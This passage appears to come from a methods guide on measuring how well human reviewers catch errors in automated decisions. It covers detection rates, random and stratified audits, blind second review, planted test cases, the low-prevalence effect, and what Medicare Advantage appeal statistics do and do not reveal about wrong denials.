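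Reviewers' beliefs about who or what made a decision also affect how well they correct some errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a grade of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, and they could work it out because the exercise listed which answers were correct. When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had marked the work, and about 1.6 if they thought an AI had. When the grade was too generous, teachers' beliefs about who had marked the work made no significant difference.

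All the teachers had the same evidence, so the label probably affected their willingness to correct a harsh grade more than their ability to notice the mistake. The experiment can't confirm this because it included no correct grades, so it couldn't measure a false alarm rate. It still suggests that an agency should track detection rates separately for errors in each direction, as it should for override rates.

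### Differences between reviewers

A team's average detection rate can hide large differences in skill. If two reviewers each handled half of the agency's cases, one might catch 350 of 500 errors and the other 50 of 500, and the team's detection rate would still be 40%.

Differences in people's ability are well documented in face recognition. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study by David Dobolyi and colleagues, who gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test and found that ability varied widely. They also compared people's judgements with those of six facial recognition systems, and found that the highest scorers generally agreed with the systems most. Dobolyi concludes that organisations need to measure how good a person is at the task, as they would for an AI model.

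The study measured how often people agreed with the systems, not how many false matches working reviewers catch. Still, it gives a reason not to treat frequent agreement as a sign of passivity, because the people who agree most in this task may be the most skilled. They may also make the same mistakes as the systems, which would make them less useful as a check.

To compare reviewers fairly, an agency should give them the same test cases or assign ordinary cases at random, and it should use many cases. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that people's scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks they get. Chance also affects scores. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 errors has a detection rate of 40%, but their long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

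Small tests often produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of cases, separately for wrong and correct recommendations. For a reviewer who catches all 20 errors and accepts all 80 correct recommendations, the corrected rates are 20.5 / 21 = 97.6% and 0.5 / 81 = 0.6%, and d′ is 4.5. A reviewer who makes no mistakes on 5 errors and 20 correct recommendations gets a d′ of only 3.4. The agency should therefore apply the correction to everyone and compare only reviewers who had the same numbers of wrong and correct recommendations.

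### Are unfair outputs harder to catch?

Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They consider this straightforward for inaccuracy, but say that anyone looking for unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. One could go further and argue from this that reviewers will be worse at detecting unfairness than inaccuracy, but only by also assuming that unfairness often shows only across many cases and that reviewers see one case at a time.

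Choosing a standard is difficult. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that no system can satisfy all of the several definitions of fairness at once. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, discusses a hiring system that invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum that the system's provider set. The person overseeing the system could still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context.

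The hiring example also supports the premise about many cases. A reviewer cannot see the gap in any single rejected application. With only 20 applicants, the gap is weak evidence, because one more invitation to a woman would remove it. If the system had invited 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

But reviewers can see some unfairness in a single file. Jakob and colleagues taught 487 people a company's rule for pay rises, which was that employees deserved one if their three performance scores averaged more than 3.5. The participants then looked at 256 close decisions by a panel of supervisors and flagged those they suspected of bias. Their d′, a measure of how well they told unjust decisions from just ones, was 1.78, which corresponds to flagging roughly 77% of the unjust decisions and 15% of the just ones. Their criterion for flagging was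 lower for denied rises than for granted ones, so they were more suspicious of denials whether or not these were unjust.

Humans, not an AI, made these decisions, and each unjust decision also broke the pay rule. Participants could find the unjust decisions by checking the scores, without thinking about gender. So when unfairness makes an individual decision wrong, reviewers can detect it as they would any other error.

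The participants were much worse at judging the overall pattern. For about half of them, the panel had denied rises to 32 of 64 deserving men and to none of the 64 deserving women. Asked afterwards how often this had happened, on a scale from 0 ("never") to 6 ("always"), they gave average ratings of 3.1 for men and 2.7 for women. They noticed which group fared worse, but thought the other group was denied deserved rises nearly as often. When the panel had instead treated women unfairly, as the stereotype would suggest, the ratings were further apart, at 3.5 for women and 2.3 for men.

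Inaccuracy can also be hard to notice when it appears only as a pattern across cases. In the heart-sound experiment, participants overrode more than half of the wrong recommendations in the last ten cases, yet only 12.5% said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said so. Whether reviewers catch an error therefore seems to depend mainly on whether it shows in one file or only across many, and both unfair and inaccurate outputs can be of either kind. None of these experiments compared people's sensitivity to unfairness and inaccuracy in the same system's outputs, so the claim that unfairness is harder to detect remains untested. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than the treating doctor to detect faults that show only across many cases, because they can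 use monitoring tools to track shifts across groups of patients.

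## Finding the errors that reviewers missed

The hypothetical agency's ordinary records don't show how many of the 9,500 accepted recommendations were wrong. To find out, the agency can reinvestigate a random sample of cases, have a second person decide those cases without seeing the first result, plant cases whose answers it already knows, or have reviewers decide some cases without the system's help.

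### Random audits

American unemployment insurance has a long-running random audit. The U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a technical description of the programme, sets out how states check the claims they deny:

1. Every week, the state lists its denials in three groups, according to whether the reason was the claimant's past earnings, the way they left their job, or a continuing condition such as being available for work.
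2. Software draws cases at random from each list, at least 150 of each type a year.
3. An investigator goes through the agency's records and contacts the claimant, employers and anyone else with relevant information.
4. The investigator decides whether the denial was right, and the state corrects wrong denials where the law permits.
5. The department weights the results to represent all denials and gives each error rate a margin of error.

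*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, reports that 11.26% of denials over past earnings in 2023 were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits. The audits behind this figure checked the state's decision, whether a person or an automated system made it. To count the errors its reviewers missed, an agency would sample only the recommendations they accepted.

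Because investigators gather new facts, this kind of audit can reveal errors that nobody complained about and that nobody could have found in the file. But some facts are no longer available, and investigators completed no interview with the claimant in 57% of the audited denials based on past earnings. They also examine only the issue on which the state based its denial.

The audit mainly requires staff time. If a full investigation takes three hours, 300 cases take 900 hours. The invented agency's reviewers handle 10,000 cases a month at an average of 2 minutes 54 seconds each, or about 480 hours in total, so the audit would take nearly twice as many staff hours as a month of reviewing. Most agencies would have to spread it over several months.

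The agency has a duty to act on what an audit finds. It should correct each wrong refusal and look for others like it. If it samples 300 of a month's 9,500 cases, each error in the sample represents about 32 in total, and most of the people affected will never hear from an investigator.

### How many cases to re-examine

Of the 9,500 accepted recommendations, 600 (6.3%) are wrong, so a random sample of 300 should contain about 19 errors. Another sample might contain 14 or 25 by chance. The usual 95% range for the true rate is:

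p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of cases. For 19 errors in 300 cases, the range is roughly 3.6% to 9.1%, or between 340 and 860 missed errors. If the agency also re-examines all 500 overrides and confirms that 400 of them corrected an error, its detection rate is between 32% and 54%. This estimate is precise enough to show that reviewers miss many errors, but not to show whether the detection rate has improved from 40% to 45%. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many cases.

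The formula is unreliable when an audit finds few errors or none. If there are none, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit of the error rate at about 3 / n. Finding no errors in 300 cases still allows a rate of about 1%, or 95 missed errors a month. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, applies the same reasoning to 40 re-examined items with no disagreements and concludes that the true disagreement rate could be about 7%. With one error, the formula can give a range that includes negative rates. For example, a specimen audit report from the U.S. Department of Labor lists an error rate of 0.76% from 131 cases, plus or minus 1.48 points. An exact calculation for one error in 131 cases gives a range of about 0.02% to 4.2%.

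Measuring rare errors requires large samples. To measure an error rate of 0.5% to within 0.25 percentage points, the agency would have to re-examine about 3,000 cases. Small groups cause a similar problem. If 5% of the accepted cases concern people who applied in a minority language, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 such cases. Even if reviewers missed errors in this group at the average rate, more than a third of such samples would contain no missed errors from the group.

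The remedy is a stratified sample, in which the agency draws a chosen number of cases from each group. Suppose it audits 150 accepted grants and 150 accepted refusals:

| Accepted recommendation | All cases | Audited | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 6,520 | 150 | 7 | 4.7% | 304 |
| Refuse | 2,980 | 150 | 14 | 9.3% | 278 |
| All | 9,500 | 300 | 21 | 6.1% (weighted) | 582 |

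The stratified sample gives a better estimate for refusals, because a simple random sample would have included only about 94 of them. To estimate the overall error rate, the agency has to multiply each group's error rate by the number of cases in the group, add the results (304 + 278 = 582) and divide by 9,500, which gives 6.1%. Dividing 21 by 300 would give 7%, or 665 missed errors, which is too high because the agency deliberately sampled a larger share of refusals than of other cases.

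Error rates can differ far more than in this example. Among the denials over past earnings in O'Rourke's figures, 6% were improper in the largest category, which held two-thirds of them. In another category, the state had recalculated the claim without considering an alternative period of earnings, and 56% of those denials were improper. That category made up only 7% of the denials over past earnings but more than a third of the improper ones.

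An agency can also check every case that looks suspicious, as long as it samples the others too. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a second AI system disputed 11 of the 300 medical statements that the first had accepted. A clinical expert checked all 11, plus a random 89 of the other 289. In the estimate of total errors, each error among the 11 counts once, and each error among the 89 counts 289 / 89 = about 3.2 times, because those 89 represent all 289. Without the random sample, the researchers couldn't have estimated how many errors both systems had missed.

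### Blind second review

A cheaper method is to have a second reviewer decide the same case from the same file. The agency randomly selects cases in which the first reviewer accepted the recommendation, and removes the recommendation, any score or explanation, and the first reviewer's decision and notes. It should mix in some cases in which the first reviewer overrode the recommendation, or the second reviewer could infer that every recommendation had been accepted. After the second reviewer records a decision, the agency compares it with the first reviewer's, and a third person resolves any disagreement.

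Having a second reader review a case costs about as much as deciding it from scratch. The second reading can reveal evidence that the first reviewer overlooked, but not a payslip that never reached the file or a mistake that both readers make. It poses little risk to claimants if the first decision takes effect as usual and the agency corrects it promptly when the second reader turns out to be right.

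Hiding the recommendation is essential, as an experiment with 410 people in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows. Participants chose themes to describe quotations from public conversations, and the majority's choices became the reference answers. The researchers scored GPT-4's choices against these answers using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missing and superfluous themes. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when the reference answers came from people who had not seen its suggestions, and 0.79 when they came from people who had. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, so its score rose only because the people who saw its suggestions chose themes closer to its own.

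These were online workers doing a subjective task, and experts might resist suggestions better. But if the agency's auditor saw the recommendations and went along with half of the wrong ones, the audit would find 9 or 10 errors instead of 19, and the reviewers would seem to miss half as many errors as they do. The result could also depend on who does the audit. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with less favourable attitudes to AI corrected more of its wrong labels.

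Seeing how the system reached its answer can also make an auditor report too many errors. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes AI auditors that checked numbers in research papers and could read instructions for recomputing them. A blind re-audit disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors they reported, in about 10 cases because the instructions calculated a different quantity. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI auditors on recommendations that came with no account of the work behind them or with accounts of varying detail. The auditors caught nearly every planted error in all conditions, but the most susceptible one rejected 96% of the correct recommendations with the most detailed account, up from 58% with none. An agency that uses AI to make audits cheaper therefore needs to blind the AI too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) likewise recommends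 that auditors who don't know the AI judge's verdict check random cases where it and others agreed.

### When auditors disagree

The reference decision depends on what counts as wrong and which facts the auditor may use, so the agency has to specify both before an audit. In 2023, for example, 97% of California's unemployment benefit denials over past earnings contained some error, but only 26% were improper. Most of the errors were procedural, and the worker would have received nothing anyway. The agency should also record whether the reviewer could have known the decisive fact, because a denial may be wrong through no fault of the reviewer, such as when a payslip is missing.

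Two auditors should independently decide at least some of the same cases, so that the agency can measure how far they agree. Suppose they both re-examine 100 accepted recommendations:

| | Auditor B: right | Auditor B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: right | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Auditor A: wrong | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two auditors agree in 90 of the 100 cases. By chance alone, they would both say "right" in 92% × 90% = 82.8% of cases and both say "wrong" in 8% × 10% = 0.8%, for a total of 83.6%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (90 − 83.6) / (100 − 83.6), or 0.39. Kappa is this low because the auditors agree on only 4 of the 14 cases in which at least one of them found an error.

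Trained specialists may do no better. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. Their kappa (in a version for three or more raters) was 0.38 on whether arthritis was present. After discussion, they classified 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate.

Those 23 images changed the study's conclusion. Fifty-one school students had judged all 50 images with and without help from an AI system. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the labels in a public database, but only from 78.4% to 80.8% when measured against the specialists on the 27 clear images. The smaller gain could have been chance. The AI had learned from the same database, so where a label was wrong, a student could be marked correct for copying the AI's mistake.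 An agency takes the same risk if it audits a system against the past decisions that the system learned from.

An agency should let its auditors leave cases undecided. If they find 19 errors in 300 cases and can't settle another 30, it should report that between 6.3% and 16.3% were wrong. Some disagreements will disappear on a second look. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a clinician judged 32 cases blind and differed from the reference answer in 15. After reading the reasoning behind the reference answers, the clinician could change each of those 15 verdicts, keep it or call the case ambiguous, and kept only one. Some of the first verdicts may have been mistakes, but the clinician may also have deferred to the reference answers, so an agency should report both the blind and the final verdicts.

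Auditors' mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. If 0.5% of accepted recommendations are wrong and an auditor also mistakes 2% of the correct ones for errors, the measured error rate will be about 2.5%, five times the true rate. A second blind check of every reported error would remove most of the false ones, but it wouldn't find errors the first auditor missed.

### Planted cases

Airports have used planted cases for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional guns and other dangerous items into X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the system shows whether the item was fictional and, if so, removes it from the image so that the screener can inspect the real bag.

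In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more fictional items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. But they found a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones, so a screener who finds 90% of fictional items will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

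Buser and colleagues needed about 100 tests per person to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones. With that many tests, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences such as compulsory training, and reaching 80% took an average of 214 tests per person. An agency with 20 reviewers would therefore need more than 4,000 planted errors, about 7% of its cases over six months. Measuring the team as a whole takes far fewer. If reviewers catch 40% of 300 planted errors, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

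In a benefits agency, the procedure could look like this:

1. Staff take closed cases with well-established answers and replace all identifying details.
2. They attach a wrong recommendation to some cases and a correct one to others, so that they can measure false alarms too.
3. They add the cases to the ordinary queue a few at a time.
4. The software blocks any resulting letter, payment or official record.
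5. It logs the decision and afterwards tells the reviewer that the case was a test.

Preparing convincing test cases is the main expense, and reviewing them takes reviewers' time away from real claimants. The agency must never put a deliberately wrong recommendation in a real person's live file, because a reviewer who missed it would harm that person. It should tell reviewers that it runs tests, but not which cases are tests.

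Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took similar precautions at an American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists who had consented to the study. The researchers gave the images fictitious names and numbers and kept them out of the official results. No radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong.

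### Rare errors are easier to miss

Evans and colleagues tested whether people overlook more cancers when cancers are rare. In the radiologists' normal work, about 1% of the images showed cancer, including the planted ones, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The sessions differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but earlier laboratory work had similar results. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time.

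People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand stronger evidence when they expect to find nothing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results and that the true effect is smaller.

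Wrong recommendations are the rare targets in a reviewer's search, so a more accurate system may lead reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors, even if they behave sensibly. Suppose a better system reduces the agency's wrong recommendations from 10% to 1%, and reviewers still tell right from wrong equally well, with a d′ of 2.03. The criterion that leaves the fewest errors rises from 1.08 to 2.26. Reviewers who adopt it will catch 11% of the errors instead of 47%. Each month they will correct about 11 of the 100 errors and introduce about 5 new ones. If a missed error does five times as much harm as an introduced one, they should override more readily and catch about 32%.

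Nearly all this evidence comes from people searching images, and reading a claimant's file may be different. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, which caseworkers rarely learn. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks without feedback in which people did the opposite and broadened a category as it became rarer. An agency that installs a more accurate system should therefore measure the detection rate again instead of assuming that it has fallen.

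Planted cases may help reviewers stay alert, but mainly to the kinds of errors those cases contain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. Adding extra trials with one of the two letters helped students find more of that letter in the ordinary trials, but no more of the other. So if an agency plants only errors about earnings, it shouldn't expect reviewers to get better at spotting errors about disability. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments in which the only remedy that worked was short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

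### Reading a score on planted cases

A good score on planted cases may overstate how well reviewers do on real ones. Planting errors makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more watchful than they would be without the tests. If the system is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases and the agency adds 300 planted errors, the share of cases with an error rises from 1% to nearly 4%. Planted cases may also be easier to spot, or become familiar. At the airport, scores rose over the years until screeners differed little from one another. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

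The mix of planted errors also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the draft got something wrong or left it out. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers. An agency can make its own planted errors more realistic by modeling them on the errors its random audits find.

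The agency can then compare how often its reviewers miss the system's own errors with how often they miss independently planted ones. Ghanem's paper on software security proposes dividing the first rate by the second. If reviewers miss 60% of the system's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. The system's errors may be harder to spot, or reviewers may be prone to the same mistakes as the system. Comparing errors of the same type and similar difficulty would help to tell these explanations apart.

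### Working without the recommendation

Reviewers who always see a recommendation may lose the ability to decide a case themselves. Ghanem therefore recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults they catch unaided. An agency could prepare 200 test cases, each with a wrong recommendation, and hide the recommendation in 100 chosen at random. Reviewers would decide all 200, and the agency would compare the results for the two groups.

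Suppose reviewers reach the right answer in 75 of the 100 cases without a recommendation and in 55 of the 100 when shown a wrong one. Seeing the wrong recommendation then lowers their accuracy by 20 points, with a margin of about 13 either way. The agency might reduce this effect by having reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation. The 25 cases they got wrong unaided suggest that they also need better information or training. If they had scored 55 both times, changing when they see the recommendation would probably not help.

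Deciding a case from scratch takes longer than checking a recommendation, so using this method often would take up a lot of reviewers' time. It is also riskier with real claims, because hiding a correct recommendation could lead a reviewer to make a mistake. The agency should compare the unaided decision with the recommendation before it sends a letter, and have a second person settle any difference. Even then, the two may agree and both be wrong, so the agency needs reference decisions to measure how many errors remain. Reviewers also know when the recommendation is missing and may take more care than usual, in which case their score will measure how well they can decide a case rather than how well they usually do.

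## What the outcomes of appeals show

Random audits and planted cases take staff time, and the agency has to choose the cases. Appeals need no such planning, because anyone who objects to a decision makes somebody look at it again. Three rates summarise the results:

- The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that the affected people challenge.
- The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that the appeal body changes in the challenger's favour.
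- The reversal share is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate. It gives the share of all adverse decisions that appeals reverse.

In its usual month, the invented benefits agency ends up refusing 3,460 claims. The system recommended refusing 2,980 of them and reviewers agreed. It recommended granting the other 480, and reviewers overrode it. On the error counts used earlier, 380 of these refusals are wrong, because reviewers missed 282 errors and introduced 98. Suppose half of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 60 of those rightly refused, and the appeal body decides every case correctly:

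| | Refusals | Appeals | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 380 | 190 | 190 |
| Right | 3,080 | 60 | 0 |
| All | 3,460 | 250 | 190 |

The appeal rate is 250 / 3,460 = 7.2%, the overturn rate is 190 / 250 = 76%, and the reversal share is 190 / 3,460 = 5.5%. In fact, 11% of the agency's refusals are wrong, but someone who saw only the overturn rate might conclude that three-quarters are.

Appeals also miss every error in the claimant's favour, because people don't appeal against decisions to pay them. Of the 700 errors left at the end of the month, 320 are claims that the agency wrongly granted.

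The agency has to link each appeal to the system's original recommendation to learn about its reviewers. If the appeal body overturns a refusal that the system recommended, the reviewer probably missed an error. If the system had recommended a grant, the reviewer probably introduced the error.

### Medicare Advantage and its algorithms

Medicare Advantage offers a large public record of appeals. In this American programme, private insurers cover about 33 million people entitled to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people. The government pays an insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer can gain by refusing care. For many expensive services, a doctor must first ask the insurer for approval, which is called prior authorisation.

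The national figures don't show which denials involved an algorithm. The most disputed tool is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth alleges that the tool replaced doctors' judgement and that staff had to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the length it predicted. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, said the tool helps plan care and doesn't decide coverage, according to the trade publication Becker's in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

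No court has settled who is right. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left the tool's role in coverage decisions for later in the case. The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the algorithm nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the timing can't separate their effects. In May 2026 the court was still resetting deadlines for the stage that decides whether the case can proceed as a class action.

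Medicare Advantage appeals therefore test insurers' initial decisions, whatever mix of people and software made them. They can't show how well human reviewers correct an algorithm, but the same calculations apply to appeals of automated decisions.

### From successful appeals to wrong denials

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that the company knew its model had a "90% error rate", based on the claim that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials. That must mean 90% of appealed denials, because the complaint also says that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, appeals would reverse 0.18% of all denials, or fewer than 2 in every 1,000. The complaint took the 0.2% from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act (ACA) insurance marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans.

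The real appeal rate is much higher but still low. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

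| Outcome in 2024 | Denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | about 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Appealed and upheld | about 91,000 | 2.2% |
| Not appealed | about 3.63 million | 88.5% |

Suppose that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. The share of all denials that were wrong must then lie between two limits:

lowest possible share = appeal rate × overturn rate

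highest possible share = 1 − appeal rate × (1 − overturn rate)

The share of denials that were wrong would be 9.3%, the lower limit, if all the denials nobody appealed were right, and 97.8%, the upper limit, if they were all wrong. The gap between the limits is always the share of denials that nobody appealed, here 88.5 percentage points, so even an overturn rate of 100% wouldn't narrow it. If the appeal body makes mistakes, the true share of wrong denials could lie outside these limits.

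### A random sample of denials

Finding out how many denials are wrong requires examining the ones that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and excluded three as ineligible. Coding experts checked each denial against Medicare's rules, and physicians examined the medical records when the decision depended on medical need. The office estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

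Treating the overturn rate on appeal as the error rate would have given a figure about six times the audit's estimate for the same year. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials, according to KFF, and insurers overturned 82% of those, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023). Insurers therefore reversed about 6.2% of all denials. From appeals alone, the error rate could have been anywhere from 6.2%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 98.7%, if every one was wrong. The audit's estimate is near the bottom of that range.

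The 13.3% is also an imperfect measure of the error rate. Some insurers applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the Medicare guidance was too vague for the office to tell whether this was allowed, so some of the denials it counted may have been permissible. The reviewers would also have been more likely to miss wrong denials, because a single physician could find a service unnecessary while a panel of three had to agree that it was necessary, and because the coding experts saw the insurer's reasons for the denial. But for the true share to be 82%, the reviewers would have had to miss about five out of every six wrong denials.

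### Who appeals

People with good cases may be more likely to appeal, which would raise the overturn rate above the error rate. If the appeal body is always right, the size of this effect follows from a short formula:

odds that an appeal succeeds = odds that a denial is wrong × (appeal rate for wrong denials ÷ appeal rate for right ones)

For 13.3% of all denials to be wrong but 82% of appealed ones, people with wrong denials would have to be about 30 times as likely to appeal as people with correct ones. That factor is the ratio between the odds for the two percentages, which are about 4.6 to 1 for 82% and 0.15 to 1 for 13.3%. About 46% of the wrong denials would have led to an appeal, compared with 1.6% of the correct ones.

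Selection on that scale is hard to believe, because patients and doctors would have to be very good at telling wrong denials from right ones. KFF suggests that many patients don't appeal because they don't know they can or find the process intimidating. Those barriers also stop people with strong cases, and may stop some groups more than others.

The trend since 2019 also suggests that the earlier appeals didn't come mainly from people with unusually strong cases. The appeal rate rose from 7.5% to 11.5% by 2024, while the overturn rate fell only from 82% to 80.7%. If the earlier cases had been unusually strong, the additional appeals should have succeeded noticeably less often. Roughly, an extra 4 appeals per 100 denials led to about 3.1 more reversals, a success rate of 78%. Many people who don't appeal might therefore win if they did. The comparison is only suggestive, because insurers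 denied a different set of requests in 2024. Also, a good chance of winning an appeal doesn't prove that the original denial was wrong.

Appeal rates also vary by service, which affects any overall overturn rate. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. In 2022 people appealed 19.6% of its denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of its denials for medical equipment but won 63.9% of those appeals. The overall overturn rate of 28.7% is close to the ambulance figure because so few people appealed equipment denials.

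### New evidence

A denial can be justified by the documents the insurer had even when the patient should have been approved. KFF points out that an overturned denial may mean the original request lacked the necessary paperwork. The remedy would then be a clearer request form or a phone call to the doctor.

A first decision may have been unreasonable even if the insurer reversed it after receiving new documents. In one case in the inspector general's sample, an insurer refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer. The doctor appealed with additional information, and the insurer reversed the denial five weeks after the original request. The physicians on the audit panel found that the original request already contained enough evidence. In another case, an insurer said it lacked information about a patient's previous use of Botox for incontinence, although the records were in the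 file.

An appeal log with a single box for "new evidence received" would wrongly suggest that the first reviewer of the CT scan was not at fault. The appeal body should record separately whether new evidence arrived and whether the original file was enough to decide the case correctly. Only the second answer helps to identify errors that the agency's reviewers missed. If the file was inadequate, the agency should also ask whether the reviewer could have noticed the gap and requested the missing document.

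### Who decides the appeal

In Medicare Advantage, the first appeal goes back to the insurer that issued the denial. If the insurer upholds it, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, also relies heavily on private plans, but it has no automatic outside review. Patients have to ask for a state hearing or, in some states, an outside medical review. The inspector general's 2023 report gives the results for 2019:

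| Who decided | Overturned | How cases arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage insurers | 82% | On appeal |
| Medicare's independent reviewer | 9% | Automatically, if the insurer upheld the denial |
| Medicaid plans | 36% | On appeal |
| Outside medical reviewers (14 states) | 46% | On request, for 5% of upheld denials |
| State hearings | 38% | On request, for 2% of upheld denials |

The office suggests that automatic review has a "sentinel effect": insurers examine appeals more carefully because they know an outside reviewer will see any denial they uphold. This would help explain both the 82% and the 9%, since insurers would have reversed most weak denials before the outside reviewer saw them.

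Newer figures fit the same explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, the only one of the three programs with automatic outside review, compared with 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the federal ACA marketplace.

But the three markets differ in other ways, including how ill their members are and which services they use. UnitedHealth is also a clear exception, having overturned 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans without automatic review. A better test would compare similar plans before and after a state introduced automatic review. If the overturn rate jumped while the initial denials stayed the same, that would show the rate depends partly on who oversees the appeal body.

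### Whether a reversal means an error

An insurer may reverse a denial because the patient's condition has worsened, or because conceding costs less than defending a decision it still thinks was right. It may also approve only part of the request. All of these count as overturned denials, but none shows that the first decision was wrong.

The 2019 audit suggests that such reversals are common. The inspector general estimated that in 2.8% of denials, the request met the coverage rules and the insurer reversed the denial within three months (95% range, 1.4% to 5.7%). Based on that year's appeal figures, insurers reversed about 6.2% of all denials. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than half of the reversals were of denials that the auditors wouldn't have called wrong. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the audit covered only one week and 15 insurers, and some reversals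 may have come after the three months.

In the same audit's sample, whenever someone appealed the denial of a request that met the coverage rules, the insurer reversed it. But insurers denied an estimated 1,631 such requests that week, and three months later they had reversed only 343 of those denials, or about 21%. The other 79% probably stood mainly because nobody had appealed.

### Why 67% after 80.7% may not be a fall

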